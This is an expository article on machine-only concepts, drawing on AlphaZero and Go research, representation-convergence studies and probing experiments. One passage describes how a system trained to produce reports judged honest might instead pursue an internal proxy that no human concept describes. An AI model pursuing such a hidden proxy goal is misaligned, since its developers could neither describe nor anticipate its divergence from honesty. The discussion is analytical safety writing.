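# Machine concepts that people lack: evidence from superhuman game programs and what it means for learned goals

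## What it means for a machine to have a concept that people lack

A machine-only concept is one that an AI system uses but that no human word or established practice covers. The idea became a research topic once programs began to outperform the best human experts, since part of a program's strength might come from distinctions that people have never drawn. Much of the direct evidence comes from chess and Go. People have studied both games for centuries, so it is possible to say roughly where human knowledge ends, and programs beat the world champion at chess in 1997 and one of the strongest Go players in 2016. The topic also matters to AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend, because developers who want to check what a system is aiming at may have no words to describe it.

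### Concepts, activations and probes

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched the chess program AlphaZero for concepts new to people. They define a concept as "a unit of knowledge", where knowledge is information that helps to solve a task, and a unit is concise and contains nothing irrelevant. For example, a person who has grasped what a beak is can find the beak on a bird they have never seen. To test a concept, they have one agent pass it on to another, and the concept counts if the second agent then does better on new cases.

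Other definitions are much looser. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025), a paper on language models that teach people how the models work, defines a machine concept as any property whose value is determined by some function of the machine, such as "neuron 1383 fires". By that standard, every large network is full of machine-only concepts, and nobody needs an experiment to prove it. Under the narrower definition, it takes an experiment to find out whether a network has any. The narrower definition also doesn't require the receiving agent to be a person, so a concept that one network can pass to another still counts even if no human ever manages to learn it.

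Researchers look for concepts in a neural network's activations. The network processes a chess position in layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers and puts out another list. The numbers a layer puts out are its activations for that position. Layer 19 of the AlphaZero network that Schut and colleagues studied puts out 16,384 of them, so each position can be treated as a point in a space of 16,384 dimensions. Researchers usually assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space, called its concept vector, and that the concept is more strongly present the further a position lies in that direction.

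Take the bishop pair, the chess player's term for having both bishops when the opponent does not. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the network registers it. She collects several thousand positions, labels each one yes or no by looking at the board, and records the activations of one layer. Then she fits a simple formula,

score = w · z + b,

where z is the list of activations for a position, w is a list of weights (one for each activation) and b is a constant. She adjusts w and b until the score is positive for the positions labelled yes and negative for the rest, and tries the result on positions that played no part in the fitting. If the formula sorts these correctly, the layer carries the information in a form that a very simple reader can pick up, and w serves as the concept vector for the bishop pair. The formula is a linear probe.

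Schut and colleagues call it a strong assumption that concepts lie along straight directions, though linear probes have recovered complex concepts from many kinds of network. A linear probe would miss a concept that the network encodes nonlinearly. Even a successful probe doesn't show whether the network uses the information to choose a move. The most serious limit here is that someone must first label positions by whether the concept is present, so a linear probe can confirm that a machine has a human concept but cannot find one that people lack. To find such concepts, Schut and colleagues had to start from AlphaZero's own preferences among lines of play.

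### AlphaZero: a network, a search and games against itself

DeepMind, a laboratory owned by Google, developed AlphaZero from its earlier Go program, AlphaGo. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) explains that both programs are built around two learned functions. The policy takes a position and gives every possible move a probability, which indicates the moves worth considering. The value function takes a position and estimates the chances of winning from it. AlphaGo used a separate network for each function, while AlphaZero uses one network for both.

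The program uses the network within a Monte Carlo tree search. Starting from the current position, it follows a move that the policy proposes, then a reply, then a reply to that, and uses the value function to score the position it reaches. Each such line of play is called a rollout. The program runs many rollouts, favoring moves that look promising or that it has hardly tried, and plays the move that comes out best. Dean stresses that the learned functions alone did not give superhuman play in Go, which came from combining the network with search.

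AlphaGo's policy first learned to imitate people by predicting about 30 million moves by strong players on an online Go server. It then trained by self-play, playing over a million games against earlier versions of itself. After each game, the training procedure made the policy more likely to repeat its moves if it had won and less likely if it had lost. Against Pachi, an older open-source program, the imitating policy won 11% of its games without any search, and the policy trained by self-play won 85%.

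AlphaGo Zero (2017) dropped the human games, and AlphaZero (2018) applied the same method to chess and to shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. AlphaZero starts from the rules and random play. Its network learns to predict the moves its search selects and the final result of the game. A better network improves the search, which in turn produces better games to train the network on. No human games or human terms enter this process. Any concepts AlphaZero shares with chess players must therefore come from the game itself and from the way such networks learn, and no human examples kept it from forming different ones. This makes AlphaZero a better test case than a language model, whose training text consists largely of human concepts already put into words.

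### What humans know, what machines know, and move 37

Schut and colleagues use two overlapping sets. H is what humans know, including their concepts and the abilities these make possible, and M is the same for machines ("know" is shorthand here and implies nothing about experience). The overlap, M∩H, holds what both have, while H−M holds what only people have and M−H holds what only machines have. They criticize interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside AI systems, for mostly treating all of M as if it lay in the overlap, by looking only for human concepts in machines.

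Their standard example of M−H is a single Go move. In March 2016 AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, then one of the best professionals, and won four. Early in the second game, Lee placed a stone on the fourth line from the right-hand edge, and AlphaGo replied with move 37, a stone diagonally next to it on the fifth line. The move baffled the professional commentators. Fan Hui, a European champion whom AlphaGo had beaten five months earlier, said, "It's not a human move." *Language Has Two Parameters* (2026), a preprint on how meanings change, discusses the remark. DeepMind's engineers put the chance that a human would play the move at one in 10,000. Lee said he had thought of AlphaGo as a calculator of probabilities until he saw the move.

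*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), which argues that people need new words for machine concepts, also places the idea behind move 37 in M−H, saying that nobody has yet understood it in general terms. The move is weaker evidence than its fame suggests, because it was a shoulder hit, a type of move every serious Go player knows. The South Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun (2026), in an article for the match's tenth anniversary, described it as a way to hold down the opponent's influence before it grows, played at a moment when no human would have played it. The move was surprising for its timing and its distance from the edge. Fan Hui needed only about ten seconds to see how the stone worked with the others on the board.

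The figure of one in 10,000 is also weak evidence. It measures how rare a move is among people, and a rare move can still rest on a familiar idea. People can find such moves too: in its statement after the match, Google gave the same odds for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, the one game he won. According to Dean, the figure comes from the policy that imitated human players, which also suggested moves to AlphaGo's search. So AlphaGo chose its own move because the search and the value function outweighed that policy's low estimate. We can't tell from the figure how much of the choice came from learned judgement and how much from looking ahead.

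Move 37 also shows that H changes over time. *Language Has Two Parameters* points out that as such fifth-line plays become common among professionals, a future player may make one without thinking of AlphaGo. Any claim that a concept belongs to M−H therefore needs a date. An idea that only machines had in 2016 may be in textbooks a decade later, which would show that it was one people could learn.

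### Degrees of absence

According to Schut and colleagues, superhuman strength can come from computing power, from new ways of reasoning over existing knowledge, or from knowledge that people lack. They group the last two together as "superhuman knowledge". This grouping suits their purpose of teaching people something, but it is too broad for deciding whether machines have concepts that people lack, because a discovery of "superhuman knowledge" in this sense may involve no new concept. That question requires distinguishing three degrees to which people can lack a concept.

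The mildest kind is a new combination, in which the program uses concepts that people have but joins or weighs them in a way that people do not. One position in the AlphaZero study is an example. A grandmaster moved his bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero instead put the bishop on g5, let Black chase it away by pushing a pawn to h6, and only then moved it to e3. The detour's only immediate effect is to move Black's pawn. A few moves later, White gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight (usually counted as nine points of material for six), and the sacrifice works because the pawn on h6 has left Black's king exposed. If the pawn had stayed on h7, White would be lost. Chess players have names for every idea here, from provoking a weakness to sacrificing the queen, but they were not inclined to combine them in this position.

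The gap is larger when people can learn a concept but have no word for it. No sentence in existing terms quite captures what the program responds to, but a person who studies enough examples learns to recognise it in new ones. A possible case is a position in which most players would press their attack on the king by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead withdraws the queen to c1 and regroups on the other side of the board, which is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues roughly label the concept "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board" and warn that any label oversimplifies it.

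These two grades are hard to tell apart, partly because any description of a new concept relies on existing words, which make it sound like a mixture of known ones. Schut and colleagues concede that a truly novel concept may need a new term. Prediction is a better test than description. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* proposes judging a person's grasp of a machine concept by how well they can predict the value the machine would assign to a new input. If a sentence in familiar terms is enough for a player to do this, the concept was a new combination of known ones. If the sentence fails but a set of examples succeeds, people had no word for the concept.

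The last grade is an unlearnable concept, one that people could not learn from any explanation or any number of examples. This possibility worries people most, but it is also the hardest to establish, because someone who fails to learn a concept in an afternoon, or from four examples, might still learn it over a lifetime of study. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, the preprint of the AlphaZero work, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) called the knowledge they found "ultimately not beyond human grasp". However, they kept only concepts that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples, so their search was unlikely to find unlearnable ones.

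All three grades differ from strength that comes only from calculating more. Programmers built early chess engines on human knowledge, and the engines outplayed people because they could examine many orders of magnitude more variations. Such an engine can find a move that no human would find and still have no concept that humans lack. If a grandmaster with unlimited time and a perfect memory would reach the same move using ideas they already have, the machine's advantage was calculation. Calculation and concepts are hard to separate in AlphaZero because training feeds search results back into the network, so a result that first took a long calculation can later come from the network without search. A surprising move, even a brilliant one, is therefore never sufficient evidence of a machine-only concept. Showing that the machine has such a concept requires finding something in the network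 that recurs across positions and can be taught.

### The claim in three steps

The concern about machine-only concepts is really a chain of three claims, and each needs evidence of its own.

The most modest claim is that machine-only concepts exist. One well-documented case would establish it, but the importance of that case would depend heavily on the kind of concept. A new combination of familiar ideas would not surprise anyone who has watched a strong player from another tradition. A concept that people have no word for would be more interesting, and one that people could not learn would change what they can hope to understand about the systems they build.

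A further claim is that such concepts become more common as systems become more capable. The existence of some machine-only concepts does not establish this. AlphaZero might have a few odd concepts while more capable systems generally come to share ours, as predicted by the convergence thesis, which holds that more capable models represent the world in increasingly similar ways. The claim should be measured by the share of machine-only concepts among those that drive a system's decisions. A rise in their number would mean little, because a bigger network can hold more concepts of every kind.

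Finally, a system may learn a goal that is defined by a machine-only concept. Suppose that developers reward a system for reports that reviewers judge honest, and the system learns to aim for some internal quantity that accompanies honesty in every training case. If that quantity matches no human concept, the developers may be unable to describe what the system is aiming for or foresee when it will diverge from honesty. Chess is only a partial model of this problem. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that motivate plans, and they note that a plan has intermediate aims that depend on the position, such as winning a particular piece or controlling more of the board. A machine-only concept could well supply an intermediate aim. But AlphaZero's final aim, the result of the game, is set by the rules and stays the same in every position, so the program cannot show what happens when the final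 aim must also be learned in training.

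## Theory: whether more capable systems should share our concepts

Nobody can count the machine-only concepts in a large network, so claims about whether they become more common as systems become more capable rest partly on theory. Some researchers think the structure of the world and the way networks learn push all capable systems towards the same concepts. Others think human concepts reflect human limits, and that a system without those limits will move away from human concepts.

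### The case for convergence

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) presented the best-known version of the convergence thesis in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They propose that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In the analogy, images and texts are the shadows, and a network that learns from enough of them recovers something of the reality that produced them.

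Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect more capable networks to represent data in similar ways. First, each task a network must perform rules out some representations, so fewer remain for a network that performs many tasks. Second, larger networks can express more functions, so if one representation is best, two large networks are more likely to both reach it than two small ones. Third, training favors simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues expect this bias to grow with network size. Otherwise, a large network might use its spare capacity to build an elaborate representation that other networks don't share.

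They also prove a version of the claim for an idealized world. Each event in this world produces exactly one image and one text, and either is enough to identify the event. A network receives pairs of observations and learns to tell those that occurred close together in time from those drawn at random. Under mild conditions, it does best if the similarity between its representations of observations a and b equals, up to a constant,

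K(a, b) = log [P(a | b) / P(a)],

where P(a) is the probability of a, and P(a | b) is its probability given that b occurs nearby. K is high for things that turn up together more often than chance would produce. Because images and texts both match events one to one, K has the same values for both, and a network trained on images ends up with the same pattern of similarities as one trained on text. Something like this happens with colors. Huh and colleagues derived one arrangement of colors from how often they appear together in images and others from language models, and all of them roughly matched the arrangement in human perception.

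To test real networks, they used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, they found the ten other images that a vision model represents most similarly. They did the same for its caption in a language model, then counted how many image-caption pairs appeared on both lists. The score is the average share of the ten that matched, from 0 to 1. Language models that predicted text better scored higher with vision models. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that solved more test tasks also had representations more like one another's.

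However, the highest score between language and vision was 0.16, about 16 times what chance would give but far from agreement. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

### What later tests found

Part of the trend came from how similarity was measured. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some similarity scores rise with network size even when the representations are unrelated. Wider layers produce more similarity by chance, and deeper networks offer more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the pairs so that images no longer went with their own captions, recomputed the score each time, and counted only what exceeded the shuffled scores.

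They applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between a pair's score and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 when the score was centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares all the similarities in a dataset at once. The correlation stayed near 0.85 when the score was the overlap of nearest neighbors. They concluded that models converge on which items are close together, but not on the distances between them or on the overall layout.

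Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubted even the agreement about neighbors. In a set of 1,024 images, a car's nearest neighbor may be any other car, because the set contains nothing closer. When they enlarged the set to 15 million, the overlap between a vision model's nearest neighbors and a language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The vision model's closest match might now be a car in the same pose, while the language model's might be a caption about the same make of car. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62 as the set grew, so the larger set alone can't explain the drop. The rise in agreement with ability had also leveled off for recent language models, at least when ability was measured by tests of reasoning and knowledge.

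*Back into Plato's Cave* and the correction by Gröger and colleagues have both met objections. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that relations between items converge across the whole dataset as well as locally, while exact distances agree much less. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that the studies disagree largely because some use stricter tests than others. Two models can agree on every item's nearest neighbors and still differ in the distances between items. An item's ten nearest neighbors among 15 million items also cover a much smaller region than its ten nearest among 1,024, which explains at least part of the collapse. The correction for picking the best pair of layers can itself remove a trend. In one family of language models, it turned an upward trend with model size into a downward one, but the corrected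 trend stayed upward when Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers. They consider it an open question whether the overall layout converges.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that untrained models were more similar to one another than trained models were, with a CKA of 0.864 against 0.612. The paper attributes much of the similarity between models to their common design and concludes that learning makes them less alike. These two numbers are not enough to rely on alone, because they are uncorrected CKA scores, which Gröger and colleagues found unreliable.

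 The comparison still shows that a similarity score means little until someone has measured what the same design scores without training.

Agreement on broad categories has survived these tests, but it is weak evidence against machine-only concepts, because nobody expected networks to lack categories such as cars. Any concepts that networks have and people lack are more likely to be fine distinctions, and agreement on those depends heavily on the kind of data. Koepke and colleagues found that six language models ordered the items within a category almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98, while vision models agreed much less with language models. Longer captions narrowed that gap only up to about 250 words.

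### Natural abstractions

Huh and colleagues argue from how networks learn, while Wentworth's *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* argues from how the world works. Most of the detail in any system has no effect on things far away in space, in time or along a chain of causes. The information that does matter at a distance fits into a short summary. To predict how fast a sled will go, for example, a person needs about a dozen variables and can ignore the positions of billions of molecules. According to Wentworth, most human concepts are summaries of this kind, and a wide range of minds and machines will arrive at roughly the same ones.

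His project outline, *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, claims that different machines would share the summaries and that the summaries are the concepts people already use. The Platonic hypothesis does not make the second claim. That claim needs its own evidence, because machines could share a summary that people have missed.

Chess gives some reason to expect that more capable systems will share our concepts. Pawn structure often shapes the game thirty moves later, while the exact square of a knight usually does not, so any strong player has reason to attend to pawn structure. But chess has no randomness, and in principle any detail of a position can decide the game. Which details a player can safely ignore depends on how far ahead they can trace the consequences. A program that traces them further than people can may need a different summary of the position, even though the game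 is the same.

Human-made data also makes the hypothesis hard to test. A commenter on *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* points out that a network trained on pictures with English captions must learn English-language concepts to predict the captions, so its agreement with people would reveal little about the world. Huh and colleagues raise a similar worry that developers often try to imitate human reasoning and may produce human-like representations for that reason.

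### The case for divergence

Chris Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI, conjectured that models' concepts converge with ours only up to a point. Evan Hubinger described the conjecture in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019), and Olah confirmed the summary. On this view, very simple models are easy to understand, but somewhat larger ones are confusing because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and rely on muddled substitutes. Stronger models become clearer again. For example, Olah found the image classifier InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet. He expected this improvement to continue until about human level, after which concepts would stay crisp but become "quite alien".

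The evidence covers only the rising part of this curve. Daniel Filan doubted even that part in a later review of the post, because a network's concepts can look human while nobody knows how the network computes them. Under the conjecture, all systems also develop along the same path, through human concepts to superhuman ones. A program that learns by itself might follow a different path and never resemble a human expert.

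When a reader asked where AlphaGo Zero would fall on the curve, Olah called his answer "wild speculation". He thought the program must have abstractions that Go players lack, and hoped that people could learn them with effort. He added that even ordinary image classifiers had taught him a great deal about telling dog breeds apart. But dog breeders may already have known the features that were new to him, so the example is weak evidence that classifiers have concepts people lack.

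A different argument for divergence comes from the philosophy of science. Buckner (2020), in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*, discusses images altered to fool a network, such as a picture of a panda that looks unchanged to people but that the network labels a gibbon. Buckner reviews experiments that suggest the network may be responding to changes in features that are "predictively useful, though inscrutable to humans", rather than to noise. Training rewards a network for predicting well, whether or not people can perceive or understand the features it uses.

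Such features might be real patterns in the world or artefacts of the network's processing, as a lens flare comes from the camera and not the scene. The distinction matters for the convergence thesis because networks of similar design could share an artefact. In his longer preprint, *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), Buckner connects the problem to the dispute over whether science can advance using models that people do not understand. Under Schut and colleagues' definition of a concept, even an artefact could count if it helped another agent solve new cases, though it would fail wherever the pattern behind it breaks down.

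Machines and people also differ in what they have to work with:

- **Senses.** Koepke and colleagues borrow the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's idea that each animal lives in its own perceptual world, a tick among gradients of heat and a bat among echoes. Huh and colleagues concede that models cannot converge fully if their inputs carry different information. This matters little in chess, where the player and the program have the same board in front of them.
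- **Memory and computing power.** A concept is useful to a grandmaster only if she can hold it in mind and apply it within minutes. A network can add up thousands of weak cues at once, none of which would be worth a person's attention.
- **Objective.** Huh and colleagues limit their argument to systems that perform many tasks. They accept that a system built for one purpose may do better with shortcuts that have little to do with reality in general.

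Of these, the difference in memory and computing power gives the best reason to expect machine-only concepts in a chess program. It also suggests that people would find these concepts hard to use and might learn them only in a rough form.

### Why agreement among models is not agreement with people

A perfect score on the neighbor test would show only that two networks agree. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) separates several claims that people often treat as one: that models share more and more structure, that this structure represents the world accurately, and that it captures the fundamental structure of reality. All of these could be true even if people lacked concepts for part of the shared structure. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Xeno-Interpretability* that two independently trained models could converge on a distinction that no human concept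 expresses.

The argument from many tasks can even be a reason to expect more capable systems to have concepts unlike ours. If fewer representations are adequate as tasks get harder, the strongest programs should have similar representations, because only a few support play at their level. People do not play at that level, so the argument gives no reason to think human concepts are among those few. It supports convergence with people only on tasks that people already do well.

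Pierucci and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect concepts beyond human language. Finite descriptions can be put in a numbered list, but the possible properties of a continuous space of activations cannot, so most of those properties have no description. This argument is too weak to help, since most possible readings on an ideal thermometer also have no description. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that the important question is which properties a trained model uses, and that only experiments can answer it.

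The two camps often measure different things. Evidence of convergence with people concerns how much of the human set of concepts (H in the AlphaZero work) is also in the machine's set (M), while a claim about machine-only concepts concerns how much of M lies outside H. A chess program could have every concept in the textbooks and a hundred more. Similarity scores would be poor at detecting the extra ones, because they average over all inputs, and a concept that matters in one position out of a thousand would barely change the average. Nearly all the evidence so far is therefore compatible with machines sharing a core of concepts with people and having others of their own.

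### Davidson's argument against alien schemes

Even without experiments, some philosophers would reject the idea of a concept that people could never grasp. Davidson (1973) argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* that nobody can make sense of a way of conceptualizing the world radically different from ours. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Davidson, Donald (1917–2003)* (1998), he associates a conceptual scheme with a set of languages that people can translate into one another. Two schemes therefore differ only if translation between them fails.

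If translation failed completely, we would have no grounds for treating the other party's noises as a language, because our evidence that noises are speech is that we can begin to work out what they mean. To make sense of the claim that the alien scheme organizes the same world in another way, we would have to identify the things it organizes, and so share concepts with it. The claim that the scheme fits the evidence also depends on translation, since for Davidson it amounts to saying that the scheme is true, and we cannot understand truth in a language apart from translating it.

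If translation fails only in places, we have to interpret the rest of what the speakers say by assuming that they mostly believe what we take to be true. Any remaining mismatch could then be a difference in belief rather than in concepts.

The argument concerns unlearnable concepts, mainly the extreme case of a machine whose concepts are all beyond us. It does not address the milder cases. A new combination uses only concepts that people already have, and people can extend their language to cover a concept that lacks a word. For example, Pierucci and colleagues mention that Russian requires speakers to distinguish lighter blue (*goluboy*) from darker blue (*siniy*), while English has one broader term. English speakers can see the difference and learn the words.

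The part about incomplete translation would also count against a single unlearnable concept, but it is less convincing for neural networks. Davidson's interpreter has only speech and behavior as evidence. A researcher can find a pattern of activations, change it and measure how the program's moves change, without being able to translate the pattern. The board, rules and result of a chess game also provide the common background that Davidson requires. And there may be concepts that we could not recognize as concepts. A chimpanzee's failure to recognize a proof does not show that mathematicians have no concept of one.

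### Predictions for a program trained without human data

If the convergence thesis extends to people, a program trained only by self-play should develop many of the concepts in chess books. These concepts should become easier to read from its activations as its play improves, and separately trained programs should develop the same ones. The program should have few concepts that people lack, and strong players should be able to learn them.

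Olah's conjecture predicts the same rise at first, but once the program passes the best human players, probes for human concepts should become less accurate, or those concepts should at least account for less of its choice of moves. If Buckner is right, some of what replaces the human concepts may be artefacts, which would work in the positions that arise in self-play and fail in unusual ones.

Both sides expect to find human concepts in AlphaZero, so finding them would not decide between the two. To do that, we need to know what happens to those concepts as the program becomes superhuman, and whether people can learn whatever the human labels leave out. Studies of vision and language models offer little guidance because, according to *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026), researchers had hardly examined convergence in models that must represent the consequences of actions.

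## Searching superhuman game programs for human concepts

Researchers need to know which human concepts a program has before they can say which of its concepts people lack. The main study that looked for human concepts in AlphaZero is *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, by McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022). One of them, Vladimir Kramnik, was world chess champion from 2000 to 2007. The team asked whether self-play had led AlphaZero to the ideas in chess books, and whether it kept them as it got stronger. They studied the network without the tree search.

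### Probing AlphaZero during its training

In this study, a concept is any function that takes a chess position and returns a number. The function for the bishop pair returns 1 or 0, and another returns the difference between the two sides' pawn counts. Many of the functions came from Stockfish 8, a chess engine whose programmers wrote its evaluation by hand. That evaluation scores a position on material (the pieces each side has), mobility, king safety, threats, space and other things chess players talk about. A longer preprint of the study, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), reports 93 functions from Stockfish. McGrath and colleagues wrote another 116, including some that test whether the side to move can capture the opponent's queen or has a pawn pinned to its king.

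They drew positions from 100,000 games in ChessBase, an archive of human games. For each concept they fitted linear probes on up to 100,000 positions and tested them on 30,000 others. AlphaZero's network passes a position through 20 blocks of layers, and its training lasted a million steps. McGrath and colleagues therefore fitted a separate probe for every block at a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training. For a concept that takes a range of values, each fit minimized

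average of (g(z) − c)² + λ · Σ|wᵢ|,

where c is the true value of the concept in a position, g(z) is the probe's estimate from the activations z, and the wᵢ are the probe's weights. The second term penalizes large weights, and λ controls how heavily. The penalty drives most weights to zero, so the probe relies on few activations and has less room to work out the concept by itself.

For these concepts the score is r², the share of the variation in the concept that the probe predicts. For yes-or-no concepts it is accuracy, rescaled so that guessing scores zero. McGrath and colleagues also fitted probes to the raw board, to the untrained network and to random labels. The probes fitted to random labels always scored zero, and for many concepts the probes fitted to the raw board and the untrained network scored low, so the later increases came from what the network had learned.

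For many of the concepts, scores stayed low until about 32,000 steps, roughly 3% of the way through training, and then climbed quickly. Within the network, they rose through about the first ten blocks and then leveled off. The preprint reports an r² above 0.75 for Stockfish's total score, which combines all its terms. This is strong evidence that AlphaZero's network contains information matching a good deal of human chess knowledge.

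*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that the probes did worst mainly on concepts involving pawns. This is surprising if pawn structure is a natural abstraction that every strong player needs. But a low score can mean that the network handles pawns differently from the particular formula the probe tests for, so it does not show that the network ignores them.

Two of Stockfish's terms became harder to read from AlphaZero's network as it improved. The score for threats rose and then fell, while the score for material fell in the later blocks after about 100,000 steps. These results are the study's strongest evidence for divergence, because Olah's conjecture predicts such a decline once a program passes human level. But both declines could have other explanations. Stockfish's term for threats is a rough calculation, so a stronger program may evaluate threats better and therefore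 match Stockfish less closely. Material may fade from the later blocks because the network has already used it and is now selecting a move.

Some of the probe's largest disagreements with Stockfish may come from a difference in how AlphaZero and Stockfish search, rather than from an unfamiliar idea about chess. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where the probe for total score was furthest off. In the 12 where the probe's estimate favored White more than Stockfish's score did, Black's queen could be recaptured during an exchange of pieces. Stockfish's evaluation doesn't need to account for the recapture, because its search continues until the exchange is over. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through, so McGrath and colleagues suggest that its network has to look ahead a little on its own.

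### Which human concepts AlphaZero's evaluation depends on

Since a probe cannot show whether the network uses a concept, McGrath and colleagues also worked in the other direction and tried to predict AlphaZero's own evaluation from human concepts. They fitted the formula

v ≈ tanh(w · c + b),

where v is the network's estimate of the result, c is a list of concept values for the position, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win).

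They first let c contain only the differences in the numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. The weights show how much each piece is worth to the network, measured in pawns. After about 128,000 steps, the weights were close to the values that beginners learn from books.

Next they used six broader terms from Stockfish. Material and space had a detectable influence by 2,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility followed after 8,000 steps, but their influence grew substantially only from about 32,000, when the probes also began to detect many concepts. The sixth term, imbalance, adjusts for the particular combination of pieces on each side. Its weight was small at 32,000 steps and soon fell back to roughly zero. Probes could still detect imbalance in the early blocks, but not in the last one. The network thus appears to carry information about a human concept that has almost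 no direct effect on its evaluation.

We can use these weights to compare the six concepts with one another, but not to measure how much of the evaluation depends on something outside the list. We would need that measurement to decide how much machine-only concepts drive AlphaZero's play.

To start looking outside the list, McGrath and colleagues used nonnegative matrix factorization, which needs no labels. It describes the activations for each position as a sum of recurring patterns, or factors, that never cancel one another out. A researcher then looks at where on the board each factor is active and tries to say what it responds to. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* reports 720 factors. People could make sense of several, but most of those in the later blocks remained unexplained.

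This and the leveling off after block ten suggest that the human concepts mostly describe the first half of the network. McGrath and colleagues think the later blocks either select moves or compute features that their list does not cover. Only the second possibility would allow for machine-only concepts, and their data do not show which is correct.

### AlphaZero's openings and Kramnik's assessment

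Chess openings reflect players' beliefs about space, mobility and king safety. McGrath and colleagues therefore compared how AlphaZero's openings changed during training with how human openings changed over five centuries.

The researchers measured the variety of first moves by entropy, in bits. An entropy of h bits is equivalent to a choice among 2^h equally likely moves. White has 20 possible first moves, and the untrained network gave them nearly equal probability, for an entropy of 4.32 bits. After a million training steps, the entropy had fallen to 2.86 bits, averaged over several training runs, or about seven equally likely moves. Human play, in contrast, became more varied over time. Recorded games from 1400 to 1800 have an entropy of only 0.33 bits, because nearly everyone moved the king's pawn two squares. By the end of the twentieth century, top-level play had an entropy of 1.87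 bits, or between three and four equally likely moves.

AlphaZero's play therefore did not develop as human play did historically, but we can infer little about concepts from this difference. A network that starts from random play necessarily begins by trying every move, while the earliest games in the archive come from people who already had a tradition of play. McGrath and colleagues make the related point that AlphaZero's record includes its games as a beginner, whereas the human record mostly shows what relatively expert players collectively knew.

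Differences between training runs bear more directly on the convergence thesis. In the Ruy Lopez, an old and much-studied opening, Black's two main options on the third move are to bring out a knight (the Berlin defense) or to advance the a-pawn to challenge White's bishop. In two of four training runs, the program gave the Berlin a probability of about 90%. In the other two, it gave the Berlin less than 8% and preferred the pawn move. Programs that differ only in their random starting point can thus settle on opposite preferences. But grandmasters today consider the two moves equally good, so all four programs could have had the same concepts and broken a tie differently.

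The timing of AlphaZero's progress does resemble a human education. It learned basic opening knowledge in a short burst between about 25,000 and 60,000 training steps. At the start, it gave Black's four most popular replies to the advance of the king's pawn a combined probability of 20%, as if all 20 legal moves were equally likely. By the end of the burst, those four replies had 80%. Material and mobility were becoming important in the network's evaluation over roughly the same period.

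Kramnik wrote a separate assessment before he saw the other results. He studied 100-game matches between versions of AlphaZero from different points in one training run. The version from 32,000 steps won every game against the one from 16,000, which Kramnik attributed to the earlier version's crude evaluation of material. The version from 64,000 steps then beat the one from 32,000 with 79 wins, 20 draws and one loss. He thought the main difference between these two was king safety, since the weaker version underestimated its opponent's attacks and overestimated its own. By 128,000 steps, the program often predicted correctly which attacks would succeed, so it sometimes accepted a sacrifice, defended and won with the extra material.

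His account fits the order in which the regression detected the same concepts, and he reached it from the games alone. However, he could only describe what he saw in a chess player's vocabulary. His comparisons also stop an eighth of the way through training, so they don't cover what the program learned afterwards.

### Hex, Go and Stockfish

Studies of other games show which of these findings depend on chess or on one laboratory's methods. In Hex, two players take turns filling cells on a board, and the first to connect their own two edges with a chain wins. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) examined an AlphaZero-style program at 21 checkpoints for nine concepts that beginners learn. The simplest is the bridge, two pieces with two empty cells between them. The pieces are effectively connected, because if the opponent fills either cell, the player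 can fill the other.

For the probes, they generated 2,500 boards per concept and subtracted the score of a control with scrambled cells. They also tested whether the program used each concept in play, which McGrath and colleagues had not done for individual concepts. Each concept had 100 test boards on which the program would win if it used the concept and lose if it did not. By the end of training, the program could use all the concepts that help to connect pieces.

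The behavioral tests began to improve before the probe scores did. Lovering and colleagues infer that the search finds a concept first and the network learns it later. This supports the idea that calculation can turn into learned judgement. It also means that an AlphaZero network could learn a concept that people lack in the same way, from regularities in what a deep search finds.

The program did much worse with dead cells, which cannot affect the result whoever fills them. Hex players learn not to waste moves on these cells, but the fully trained program still did so in about a quarter of the tests. Lovering and colleagues suggest that it has no reason to avoid a wasted move that leaves the result unchanged. The concept of a dead cell is therefore close to an example of H−M, since people have it and the machine has it only in part. The gap comes from the objective, because the program's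 training rewards only the result, while people also value play that makes sense to them.

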